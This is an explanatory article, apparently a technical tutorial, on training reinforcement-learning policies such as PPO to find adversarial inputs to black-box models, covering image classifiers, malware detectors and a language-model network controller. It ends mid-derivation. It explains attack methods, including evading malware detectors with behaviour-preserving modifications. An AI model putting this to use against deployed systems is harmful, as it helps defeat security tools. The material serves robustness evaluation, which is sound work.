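# Finding adversarial inputs to black-box models with proximal policy optimization

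## What the search looks for and what it can see

An adversarial input is an allowed input that someone picks because it makes a machine-learning model err. Evaluators look for such inputs to learn how badly a model can perform, which its average score on a test set does not reveal. If they can access the model's internals, they can use calculus to find the change to an input that raises the error fastest. But many models are available only through a web interface that takes an input and returns an answer. Evaluators then have to search by sending one input after another, using the answers to choose the next. One way is to train a second model to propose inputs, with a reward based on the error of the first model, called the model under test. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model being trained, is one algorithm for training the second model.

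The best-known adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took an image that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted the numbers in it by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two images look the same to a person, but the classifier went from 58% confidence in "panda" to 99% confidence in "gibbon", according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. To find the change, the researchers needed the classifier's weights. They used them to compute a gradient, which shows whether raising each number in the image would raise or lower the error, and then moved each number in the direction that raised it.

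An adversarial input has to make the model give a wrong answer for the input it received. The change doesn't have to be invisible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, though nobody can see the change to the panda. Keeping the change small is a convenient way to make sure that a different answer from the model is wrong, since a photograph of a panda altered by less than one percent still shows a panda.

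### The largest error or the smallest change

Let $x$ be the starting input, $y$ its right answer, $\delta$ the change and $f(x+\delta)$ the output of the model under test. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, a study that trains image searches with PPO, set out the two standard goals. The first is the largest error within a fixed distortion:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

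Here $L$ is a measure of error, $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the most distortion the evaluator allows. The second goal is the smallest distortion that causes an error at all:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq y$$

where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$, so the condition says that the top-scoring class is no longer the right one. In the targeted version of either goal, the model must give one particular wrong answer, which is harder to bring about than just any error.

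Both goals depend on the smallest distortion that fools the model on a given photograph, $d$. Suppose $L$ is the margin, the best wrong class's score minus the right class's, which is positive exactly when the model errs. Then a perfect search for the largest $L$ within a distortion budget $\epsilon$ will fool the model if and only if $\epsilon$ is at least $d$. Real searches are imperfect, so the distortion they find is only an upper bound on $d$.

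The size of a change depends on the norm. Two are common, and lecture notes from MIT by Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe both. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

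Some searches use a third measure, $L_0$, which counts how many numbers changed and ignores by how much.

These budgets permit very different changes. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which is common for such images, lets each number change by up to 0.031. Changing all of them by that much gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. Domico and colleagues set an $L_2$ budget of 0.3 in their main experiments. Spread evenly, that budget changes each number by 0.005, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit scale, but the search can also use it all to change a single number by 76 steps. A result under one norm therefore does not carry over to the other, even on the same images.

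For inputs other than images a norm may mean little, because changing one word can reverse a sentence. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a suite of black-box tests that edit the text of a request, replaces the norm with a rule that the edit must leave the right answer unchanged. No program can check the rule while the search runs, so reviewers enforce it afterwards. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, drop the starting input as well. They test a controller, built on a language model, that decides how to route traffic through a network. Their goal is the traffic pattern $I$ that makes it do worst against an optimal solver:

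$$\max_{I\in\mathcal{X}}\;\big[\,Q_{\text{opt}}(I)-Q_{\text{LLM}}(I)\,\big]$$

$Q$ is the quality of a routing decision, such as how much traffic gets through, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of patterns that the network's operator considers realistic. Because the solver computes the right answer for each pattern, the search can try any pattern in $\mathcal{X}$, not only those close to a known case.

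### What a query returns and what it costs

With black-box access, the evaluator can send an input to the model under test and read the output, but knows almost nothing else about the model. Each such exchange is a query. The US standards agency NIST (2025) contrasts this with white-box access, where the evaluator has the model's architecture and parameters. It divides black-box searches by whether a query returns the model's confidence in each class (score access) or only the final answer (label-only access).

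Seeing scores rather than only labels makes a large difference in practice. Suppose a change lowers the score for "panda" from 0.58 to 0.55. A searcher who sees scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only labels gets "panda" both times and learns almost nothing from the query. The two kinds of search therefore tend to start from different images. According to *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a score-based search usually starts from a correctly classified image and pushes it towards an error, while a label-only search starts from an image the model already gets wrong and shrinks its distance to the original. This is also why label-only work often adopts the smallest-distortion goal. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) notes that searches without scores often need more queries.

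Real services fall in between. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, describe a commercial image service that returned scores for only a few top classes, and those scores did not sum to one. A service can also distort its scores on purpose. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the top answer unchanged but alters the other probabilities to mislead a search. An evaluator with score access should know whether the service alters the model's scores before returning them.

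A black-box search uses money and time mainly on queries, and NIST calls reducing their number the primary challenge. Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of a service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018, so a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Alizadeh and colleagues have to wait for a remote language model and an optimization solver to run for every traffic pattern they score. Evaluators therefore set a query budget in advance, which caps the number of queries, usually for each starting input.

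The success rate is the share of starting inputs for which the search finds an error before the budget runs out. It depends on which starting inputs are used, so these need checking before two rates are compared. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, start only from images that the classifier gets right, and count a search as a failure if it finds no error within 10,000 queries. Domico and colleagues write that their success rate at zero distortion is the classifier's ordinary error rate, so their figure includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. Both studies average the number of queries over successful searches only, so a search that gives up on the hard images can appear to need few queries.

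### Reinforcement learning as a way to search

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make decisions by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a textbook-length overview, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step the agent has a state, which is the information it can act on. It takes an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is a run of these steps from a start to a stopping point. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the average total reward per episode.

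In a search for adversarial inputs, the agent is the searcher and the model under test is part of the environment. Three of the studies above apply these terms quite differently. Only Domico and colleagues use PPO. The other two use versions of soft actor-critic, another algorithm described in the same terms.

| | Domico and colleagues | Krone and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
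| State | Current image, its true label and the classifier's scores | The original image, which never changes | Current traffic pattern |
| Action | Change five numbers in the image, each by at most 0.05 | Propose a complete change to the image | Edit several traffic demands |
| Reward | Fall in the log-probability of the right class | Log-probability of the best wrong class minus that of the right class | Traffic that the optimal solver routes minus traffic that the controller routes |
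| Episode | Steps until an error or a step limit | One step | A series of edits from a valid starting pattern |

The middle column describes a single-step search, in which every sample is a complete input and receives its reward immediately. The searches in the other two columns build an input piece by piece.

The policy in such a search is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ from which the searcher draws actions at random. Training adjusts its parameters, $\theta$. The policy can be very simple. For a small image, Krone and colleagues keep a mean and a spread for each of the 3,072 numbers in the change to the image, and draw from the resulting normal distributions. Domico and colleagues use a neural network that takes in the current image and outputs the distribution for the next action.

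Training raises the expected error of what the policy draws. For a single-step search with one starting input, this objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws of $\delta$ from the policy. Say there are only three possible changes, with errors of 1, 2 and 4, and the policy picks them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then $J$ is 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.8. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, $J$ rises to 3.5. It can never pass 4, and it gets there only when the policy always picks the worst change. So pushing $J$ up is an indirect way of pursuing the first of the two goals, the largest error within a fixed distortion. For the second goal, the reward also has to charge for distortion.

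When an episode has several steps, $J$ is the expected sum of its rewards. With the reward in the table's first column, each step's fall in log-probability starts where the previous one ended, so the rewards add up to the total fall from the first image to the last. Domico and colleagues discount later steps slightly, so their sum differs a little from this total.

$J$ is an average, but the evaluator is looking for the worst case. A policy with a mediocre average may still find an input that causes a severe failure during the search, so the evaluator should log every query and keep the worst input. Krone and colleagues stop at the first error, even if the policy is still poor.

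### Which gradient PPO needs

PPO is a policy gradient method, and the name often makes people wonder how it can work when the model under test gives no gradients.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient $\nabla_x L$, the rate at which the error changes as the input changes. Computing it exactly requires tracing the error back through the model under test, which black-box access rules out. A policy gradient method instead uses the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the rate at which the expected error changes as the policy's own parameters change. The evaluator built the policy, so they can differentiate it.

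The searcher draws changes from the policy, sends each one to the model under test as a query and computes the resulting error. Training then makes the changes with high errors more probable and the others less probable. This update requires only the error values from the model, along with how each change's probability depends on $\theta$. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) explains that this kind of estimate requires sampled values of the function, while the main alternative requires the function's derivatives. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) therefore lists black-box simulators among the systems this method suits.

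The search also works in principle when the error has no useful slope. Under label-only access, let the error be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. As a function of the image, this error is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1. But $J$ is now the probability that a draw from the policy is misclassified, and with bell curves like those above, that probability changes smoothly as the curves shift. However, until some draw is misclassified, every reward is 0 and the estimate carries no information.

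Without $\nabla_x L$, the search has to rely on noisy estimates from random draws. An estimate from a few dozen draws can be far off, and a more accurate one takes more queries. PPO adds a learned value baseline and a clipped objective to make progress steadier with the same draws. Random search and evolution strategies also work from sampled errors alone, so PPO has no advantage over them in not needing the model's gradients.

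### A fresh search or a reusable policy

An evaluator can start from nothing for each input. Krone and colleagues do this, training a new policy for every image and discarding it once it has found an error. Or the evaluator can train one policy on many starting inputs and then apply it, with its parameters fixed, to inputs it has never met. The objective then averages over starting inputs as well:

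$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\,\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training inputs, and the policy must now observe $x$ before it proposes a change. Domico and colleagues train on half of a set of test images and measure success on the other half.

The two camps disagree about what a black-box search is for. Krone and colleagues hold that it should treat each input independently and use as few queries as possible, which leaves no place for a separate training phase. Domico and colleagues argue that starting over every time throws away what earlier searches learned, and that a persistent attacker would not do that. Both descriptions seem fair, and the choice between them depends largely on how many inputs the evaluator means to test. If training a reusable policy takes $T$ queries, each new input then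 needs $r$ queries, compared with $s$ for a fresh search. Assuming both succeed equally often, the reusable policy uses fewer queries in total only after $T/(s-r)$ inputs. With a million training queries and a saving of 100 queries per input, that is 10,000 inputs. A queries-per-input figure that leaves out $T$ is therefore the full query count only for someone who already has the policy.

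## Choosing the inputs, the steps and the reward

Before training a search policy, an evaluator has to build the policy's environment. This requires deciding what the policy may change, whether it proposes a complete input at once or builds one in steps, how to keep every input within the allowed set, and what to reward.

### What the policy may change

A policy that controls every number in an input separately can make any change the perturbation budget allows, but it has a lot to learn. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers, and each query returns only one reward for all of them. Evaluators therefore usually give the policy fewer choices.

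For large photographs, Krone and colleagues train a policy to produce a change of only 32 by 32 pixels, which their program enlarges to cover the photograph. Because the search alters patches rather than single pixels, it can't find errors that depend on finer detail.

Another option is to have the policy choose named transformations instead of pixel values. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) let their policy rotate an image, darken it and change its saturation, which gives 125 combinations. A finding such as "fails on dark, tilted photographs" is more useful to an engineer than a pattern of pixel changes. However, the search can only find failures that these transformations can produce. An evaluator could also test every combination on an image with 125 queries, so training a policy is worthwhile only if it needs far fewer.

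Longer lists make exhaustive search infeasible. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to test detectors of malicious Android programs. Its policy picks from a fixed list of modifications that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. For the most widely used way of representing these programs, the list has 3,143 entries, so there are more than two quadrillion ways to choose five modifications.

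### One step or many

Learning is simple in a single-step search because the policy's actions have no later consequences. The critic, the learned model that predicts rewards, only has to predict the result of one query, and Krone and colleagues manage with a single hidden layer of six units. The drawback is that one reward covers thousands of numbers, so a single query doesn't show which of them helped.

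In a multi-step search, each action is small and the policy observes the effects of earlier ones, so it can act differently when the runner-up class is "cat" than when it is "ship". But if every step requires a query, a long search uses many queries, and the training algorithm has to assign credit for the error at the end across several hundred steps.

Sagar and colleagues use each formulation for a different purpose. Their policy first takes large, scattered jumps to find regions where the model fails. It then takes small fixed steps from a known starting point to measure how much an image must change before the model errs. In this second search, they subtract 5 from the reward for every step so that the policy learns to reach the failure in few steps.

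A step also doesn't have to use a query. McFadden and colleagues train a policy that chooses, at each step, whether to modify the program again or submit it to the detector. They know in advance how each modification changes the program's representation, so the policy can observe the result without querying the detector. When the detector used in training had the same design as the one under test, the search averaged 3.6 queries per program.

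### Keeping every input allowed

Some limits can go into the formula that turns an action into an input. Krone and colleagues compute the altered image as

$$p(x,\delta)=\text{clip}\big(x+\epsilon\tanh\delta,\;0,\;1\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$, and clipping keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.031, a pixel is 0.99 and the draw is 2, the sum is about 1.02, which clipping reduces to 1. Every draw therefore produces an allowed image, so the search never queries the model with a forbidden one.

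When the policy chooses from a list, the evaluator can mask the entries that don't apply. A policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces the score of a forbidden action with a large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. If one of four equally likely actions is masked, the probability of each of the other three rises from 25% to about 33%. McFadden and colleagues mask modifications that would conflict with earlier ones or add nothing new.

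The alternative is to permit invalid actions and subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared the two approaches by training PPO agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game. An agent had to pick a unit by its square on the map. On the largest map, only two of 576 squares usually held a unit it could use, so a random pick was valid 0.35% of the time. With masking, the agents averaged a return of 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per invalid action, they reached 40 only on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01, and they averaged no more than 1 on the three larger maps with any of the penalties. On the smallest map with a penalty of 1, the agents learned to pick no invalid units, but they also gathered no resources.

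The game is very different from a search for adversarial inputs, but the same thing can happen in any search where most actions are invalid. The agents also came to depend on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the average return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17. An evaluator who trains a reusable policy with a mask therefore has to keep the mask when applying the policy.

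PPO's updates compare an action's probability under the new and old policies. A mask is part of the policy, so those probabilities must include it. Huang and Ontañón also tried using the mask to draw actions but not to compute updates. On the largest map, these agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the mask was used for both. Squashing and clipping happen after an action is drawn, so they count as part of the environment, and PPO needs the probability of the action before they change it.

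### Rewarding the end, the label or every step

The simplest reward comes at the end of an episode and depends only on whether the search succeeded. *SABER* (2026), a study of robot controllers, gives a reward of 1 if the robot completes its task on the original instruction and fails on the altered one, and 0 otherwise. The comparison with the original run excludes failures that would have happened anyway. If the policy changes nothing, it gets a fixed negative reward.

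A terminal reward matches the goal exactly, but the policy learns nothing from it until an episode succeeds. If 1% of episodes succeed and each update uses 50 episodes, about 61% of updates include no successful episode.

An evaluator who sees only labels is largely limited to rewards of this kind, although penalties can make them more informative. The reward in *REPLICANT* is +100 when the detector labels the modified program harmless, −1 when it detects the program, and −1 for every modification. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a success always outweighs the penalties. If a search makes four changes, is detected, makes two more and then succeeds, it earns 100 − 6 − 1 = 93. If it succeeds at the first attempt after three changes, it earns 97. Successes therefore differ in value, even though the detector returns only one of two labels.

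Early in training the detector catches nearly every submission, so the policy could learn from the detection penalty never to submit. McFadden and colleagues prevent this by forcing a submission on every tenth step of training. A forced submission gets zero reward even when it succeeds, so the policy can only receive the reward of 100 by choosing to submit.

This training needs many queries, which go to a substitute detector that the researchers built from separate data. The detector under test receives at most 20 queries per program. Without a substitute, learning from a label-only reward would take many more queries to the detector under test.

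With score access, the evaluator can reward every step that lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. McFadden and colleagues do this in a second version of their search, which has full access to the detector, and report that training converges faster. That version also removes the agent's choice of when to submit, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. They also compare their search with five earlier reinforcement-learning designs in the same environment. One of these, which also uses PPO, gives a reward of 10 for a success and otherwise a reward equal to the fall in the detector's score. All five had success rates between 5.6 and 22.2 points lower, but they also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either.

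### How rewards per step add up

Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the model's confidence in the right class after $t$ steps. If each step earns the fall $\ell_t-\ell_{t+1}$, then over $T$ steps everything in the middle cancels:

$$(\ell_0-\ell_1)+(\ell_1-\ell_2)+\dots+(\ell_{T-1}-\ell_T)=\ell_0-\ell_T$$

If the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, then 0.45, then 0.30, the three rewards are 0.405, 0.288 and 0.405. They add up to about 1.10, the logarithm of 0.90/0.30. Rewarding each step therefore sets the same goal as giving one reward at the end for the total fall, but the policy gets information after every query.

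The cancelling is exact only if later rewards count in full. With a discount of 0.99, a reward counts for 1% less with each step, so it counts for half after 69 steps and for 5% after 300. This hardly matters over a few steps, but the successful searches of Domico and colleagues took roughly 300 queries on average when they aimed for the largest error. For the same total fall of 1.10 over 300 steps, the discounted sum is 1.10 if the whole fall comes in the first step, 0.35 if it comes in equal parts, and 0.05 if it all comes in the last step. The discount therefore penalizes slow searches, which suits an evaluator who pays for each query. It also means that training gives an action little credit for anything that happens hundreds of steps later.

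A classic result covers the case where an evaluator has a goal already and wants to add hints along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards of the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem, adding such rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. The discounted extras cancel in the same way as above, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. An evaluator could keep the terminal reward for an error and use $-\ell$ as the potential, and each fall in confidence would then be a hint.

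*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ can change which policy is best, and that setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode removes the problem. Without this change, a search that runs out of steps after lowering the model's confidence without causing an error is still rewarded for coming close.

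Bonuses that don't have this form can let a policy keep collecting reward without ever finding an error. Suppose the evaluator rewards every fall in confidence and ignores every rise. A policy can then lower the confidence, undo the change and repeat, collecting a reward on each loop. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that under such a bonus the undiscounted reward grows in proportion to the number of loops.

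Even when the rewards add up correctly, a drop in confidence in the right class doesn't always cause an error. Suppose a ten-class classifier starts with 0.90 confidence in the right class. One change lowers this to 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, so the right class still comes first. Another lowers it to 0.48 and raises a single wrong class to 0.49, which causes an error. The first change earns a reward of 1.10 and the second only 0.63. Krone and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding the margin between the right class and the most likely wrong one. Domico and colleagues also used a margin, without the logarithms, in a March 2025 version of their paper, before they switched to the confidence in the right class alone.

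### A PPO search step by step

The version of Domico and colleagues' search that aims for the largest error within a distortion budget repeats these steps until the episode ends.

1. From the current image, its label and the classifier's scores, the policy network draws five positions and a change of at most 0.05 for each.
2. The program applies the changes. If the total distance from the original image now exceeds the budget of 0.3, it scales the whole change back to 0.3.
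3. It sends the resulting image to the classifier, which costs one query.
4. If the confidence in the right class fell, the new image becomes the current one. Otherwise the program discards it and keeps the old one.
5. The reward is the fall in log-confidence, or zero if the program discarded the image.

A search can reach the $L_2$ budget of 0.3 early. Five changes of 0.05 have a combined $L_2$ length of 0.11, so if every step alters new positions at full size, the eighth accepted step exceeds the budget. Most of a 300-query search can therefore take place at the edge of the budget, where each new change slightly shrinks the earlier ones. The average distortion of the successful searches, 0.29 to 0.30, is consistent with this.

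The second version of the search looks for a small distortion instead. It has no fixed budget, and its reward for a step is

$$\big(\ell_t-\ell_{t+1}\big)+c\,\big(\|x_t-x_0\|_2-\|x_{t+1}-x_0\|_2\big)$$

The first bracket is the fall in log-confidence, and the second is negative when the step moves the image further from the original. The program keeps a change only if this sum is positive.

Domico and colleagues are inconsistent about where the weight $c$ belongs. They multiply the distortion by $c$ in the rule for keeping a change and in their analysis of the settings, but in their formula for the reward they multiply the fall in confidence by it. Their results suggest that $c$ multiplies the distortion. When they raised $c$ from 0.001 to 0.1, the success rate and the distortion both fell, as they would under a heavier penalty on distortion. A heavier weight on confidence should have raised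 both. Even at $c = 0.1$, the penalty is small. For a full-size first step it is 0.011, so the program keeps the step if the confidence falls by a little over 1% of its value.

Both versions trained for 1,200 PPO updates with a discount of 0.99. The clip range, which sets how far the probability of an action can move before PPO stops rewarding further change, started at 0.1. Both the clip range and the learning rate shrank steadily to zero during training. Each step uses one query, so at 2,048 steps per update, a common setting, 1,200 updates would take about 2.5 million queries.

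### How much of the success comes from training

Domico and colleagues ran both versions against three image classifiers on two datasets, CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). With the fixed budget, the success rate rose over training by an average of 8.7% on ViT-B/16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on VGG-16. The number of queries per successful search fell by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% on SVHN.

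The change in success rate is probably given in percentage points and the change in queries as a relative percentage. Elsewhere in the paper, Domico and colleagues describe the difference between success rates of 0.48 and 0.65 as 17%, and the difference between 273 and 186 queries as 31%. On this reading, training raised the success rate by up to 13.2 percentage points and reduced the number of queries by up to 16.9%.

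The final success rate on VGG-16, averaged over the training images of both datasets, was about 0.62. The rate before training was around 0.48 if training added 13.2 percentage points, or around 0.54 if the 13.2% was relative after all. Either way, the search reached more than three quarters of its final success rate without any training.

The reason is the rule in step 4. An untrained policy proposes more or less random changes, and the program keeps only those that help. This is random hill climbing, which Javeri and colleagues describe as common in black-box work and which needs no policy network. Suppose half of all random changes lower the log-confidence by 0.1 and the other half raise it by 0.1. They would cancel out on average without the rule, but with it the average query lowers the log-confidence by 0.05, so 20 random guesses take the confidence from 0.90 to about 0.33.

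The final success rate therefore measures the policy and the rule together. To find out what the policy learned, an evaluator has to compare it with an untrained policy in the same environment. The gain from training also depends on the environment. In the March 2025 version, Domico and colleagues allowed three changes of at most 0.01 per step and a budget of 0.5. They reported that success rose by 19.4% and the median number of queries fell by 53.2%, both much larger changes than in the later version. They changed several settings between the two versions, so the cause is unclear, but blind guessing may achieve less with such small steps, leaving more room for training to help.

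McFadden and colleagues compared their trained policy with a control that chose at random both what to change and when to submit. Both used the same environment, list of modifications and masks. When the substitute detector and the target detector had the same design, the control succeeded on 62.6% of programs and the trained policy on 96.6%. Over all pairings of substitute and target, the figures were 59.4% and 78.8%. The gain varied widely between detectors. In the matched tests, training added 17 percentage points against one detector, where random choices already succeeded on 83% of programs, and 73 points against another, where they succeeded on 17%.

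The keep-if-better rule also discards every change that temporarily raises the confidence, even one that would have made a larger fall possible later, so the search can get stuck. After the program discards a change, the policy receives the same image, label and scores as before. If it always picked its most probable action, it would propose the same rejected change until the steps ran out, so it has to keep sampling its actions even after training.

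The rule does have the clear benefit of preventing the looping described earlier. The reward in this search is never negative, which would normally encourage looping, but the rule keeps the confidence from going back up, so the agent can't exploit a loop.

### Enforcing the distortion limit or charging for it

The two versions of the search also handle distortion differently. One enforces a limit at every step, while the other only penalizes distance in the reward. Training helped the version with the enforced limit more. With the penalty, training raised the success rate by only 5.1 points on ViT-B/16, 5.6 on ResNet-50 and 9.7 on VGG-16, and it reduced the number of queries only on VGG-16, by an average of 6.6%. Domico and colleagues attribute this to the policy with the penalty having to learn from the reward what the other policy gets from the environment, which fits the results with masks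 and penalties in the strategy game.

The final success rates are harder to compare, because distortion varied widely among the searches that were penalized for it. On the training images, their average distortion ranged from 0.11 for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, where they succeeded 19% of the time, to 0.41 for VGG-16 on SVHN, where they succeeded 65% of the time. These averages are well below and well above the other version's limit of 0.3. An evaluator who has to report robustness within a stated limit should enforce that limit, since a penalty discourages large distortions but doesn't rule them out. A penalty makes more sense when there is no reason to choose a particular limit and the evaluator wants to know how small a change is enough.

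### Errors that do not count

A search will find whatever earns the reward, including inputs from which the evaluator learns nothing. *SPOOF* (2025) shows that even a very simple search can do this. It starts from a blank image, sets one randomly chosen number in it to a random value, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in a target class goes up. Repeating this many times produces images that depict nothing but that the classifier confidently assigns to a class. Because these images have no correct label, they are little help in judging how the classifier handles photographs. A PPO search could produce similar images if its only reward is confidence in a wrong class and distortion is not limited.

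Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran into this problem with a simulated self-driving car. Their search controlled the movements of pedestrians at a crosswalk and the noise in the car's sensors, and it looked for situations in which the car and a pedestrian came too close. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, it returned 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian ran towards a car that had already stopped, so the car could not have prevented the failure. The reward did not depend on what caused a failure, and it penalised runs that ended without one according to the distance left between car and pedestrian, so sending the pedestrian at the car was an easy way to get a high reward.

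In a simpler test with one pedestrian, they counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a formal set of driving rules for more than a certain share of the run. The share of the run spent breaking the rules also replaced distance in the penalty. They trained the policy with trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common kind of collision. Under the new one, every collision involved improper driving, which in most cases lasted for more than a quarter of the run. Changing the definition worked better than asking only for variety, which in the larger test still left 15 of 25 failures caused by a pedestrian. But the search can now find only failures that involve breaking the driving rules, so it gets no reward if the car obeys them and still hits someone whom a careful driver would have avoided.

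An input that fails the validity check has to receive a lower reward than any valid input can earn. Zero is too high with a reward like that of Krone and colleagues, because every input that the model classifies correctly scores below zero. For example, if the right class has a confidence of 0.90 and its closest rival 0.05, the reward is −2.89. If invalid inputs scored zero, the policy would learn to produce them.

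Combining several scores can cause a similar mistake. In their tests of an image generator, Sagar and colleagues ask people to rate each picture for bias and for quality, typically from 0 to 10, and multiply the two ratings. An invalid picture, such as a completely black one, gets a −1. This works if only one rating is −1, but two would multiply to +1, more than a valid picture with no bias would get.

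When no formula defines validity, the evaluator can train a model to judge it. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) used a generative model, which learns what normal inputs look like, to check test inputs from three existing generation methods. All three methods produced a significant number of invalid inputs, which inflated the measures of how thoroughly the tests covered the network. Building the check into the search, so that it generated only inputs the check accepted, was effective at removing invalid ones.

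A learned check also makes mistakes, and the search may find them. If the reward requires an input to fool the model under test and pass the check, an input that the check misjudges gets the same reward as a real failure. The search can also change an input's correct label while keeping the input valid. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that automated checks accepted 84% of generated inputs, but that the inputs did not always keep the expected label. If a search turns a handwritten 3 into a readable 8 and the model answers "8", the program records an error although the model is right. People therefore need to look at the inputs a search returns before counting them as failures.

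## Estimating the gradient with a value baseline

Training uses the rewards from the environment to estimate the gradient of the expected reward, $J(\theta)$, and updates the policy's parameters, $\theta$, with that estimate. PPO's value baseline makes the estimate less noisy without using more queries.

### From rewards to a gradient

Take a single-step search on one starting input, and let $R(\delta)$ be the reward for the change $\delta$. If there are finitely many possible changes, the expected reward is

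$$J(\theta)=\sum_\delta \pi_\theta(\delta)\,R(\delta)$$

The rewards come from the model under test and don't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\delta \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\delta)\,R(\delta)$$

This sum covers every change, including the ones that nobody has queried. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(\delta)$ turns it into an average over draws from the policy:

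$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\delta \pi_\theta(\delta)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\delta)}{\pi_\theta(\delta)}\,R(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\delta)\big]$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\delta) = \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\delta)/\pi_\theta(\delta)$. If the changes $\delta$ are continuous, integrals replace the sums. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\delta)$ is called the score function and is unrelated to the class scores that a classifier returns. Moving $\theta$ a small step along this vector makes $\delta$ more probable.

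The evaluator can now draw $n$ changes, query the model with each, and average:

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R(\delta_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\delta_i)$$

This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. If the policy is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score function for the mean is $(\delta-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Each draw with a positive reward therefore moves the mean towards that draw, and a larger reward moves it further.

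In a multi-step search, the probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Its logarithm is a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. Each step contributes its score function, multiplied by the sum of the rewards that follow it, to the gradient estimate.

### Why a baseline leaves the mean unchanged

If every reward is positive, every draw pulls the policy towards itself, and the policy improves only because some draws pull harder than others. Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the reward makes below-average draws push the policy away instead. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the baseline's own contribution is zero:

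$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

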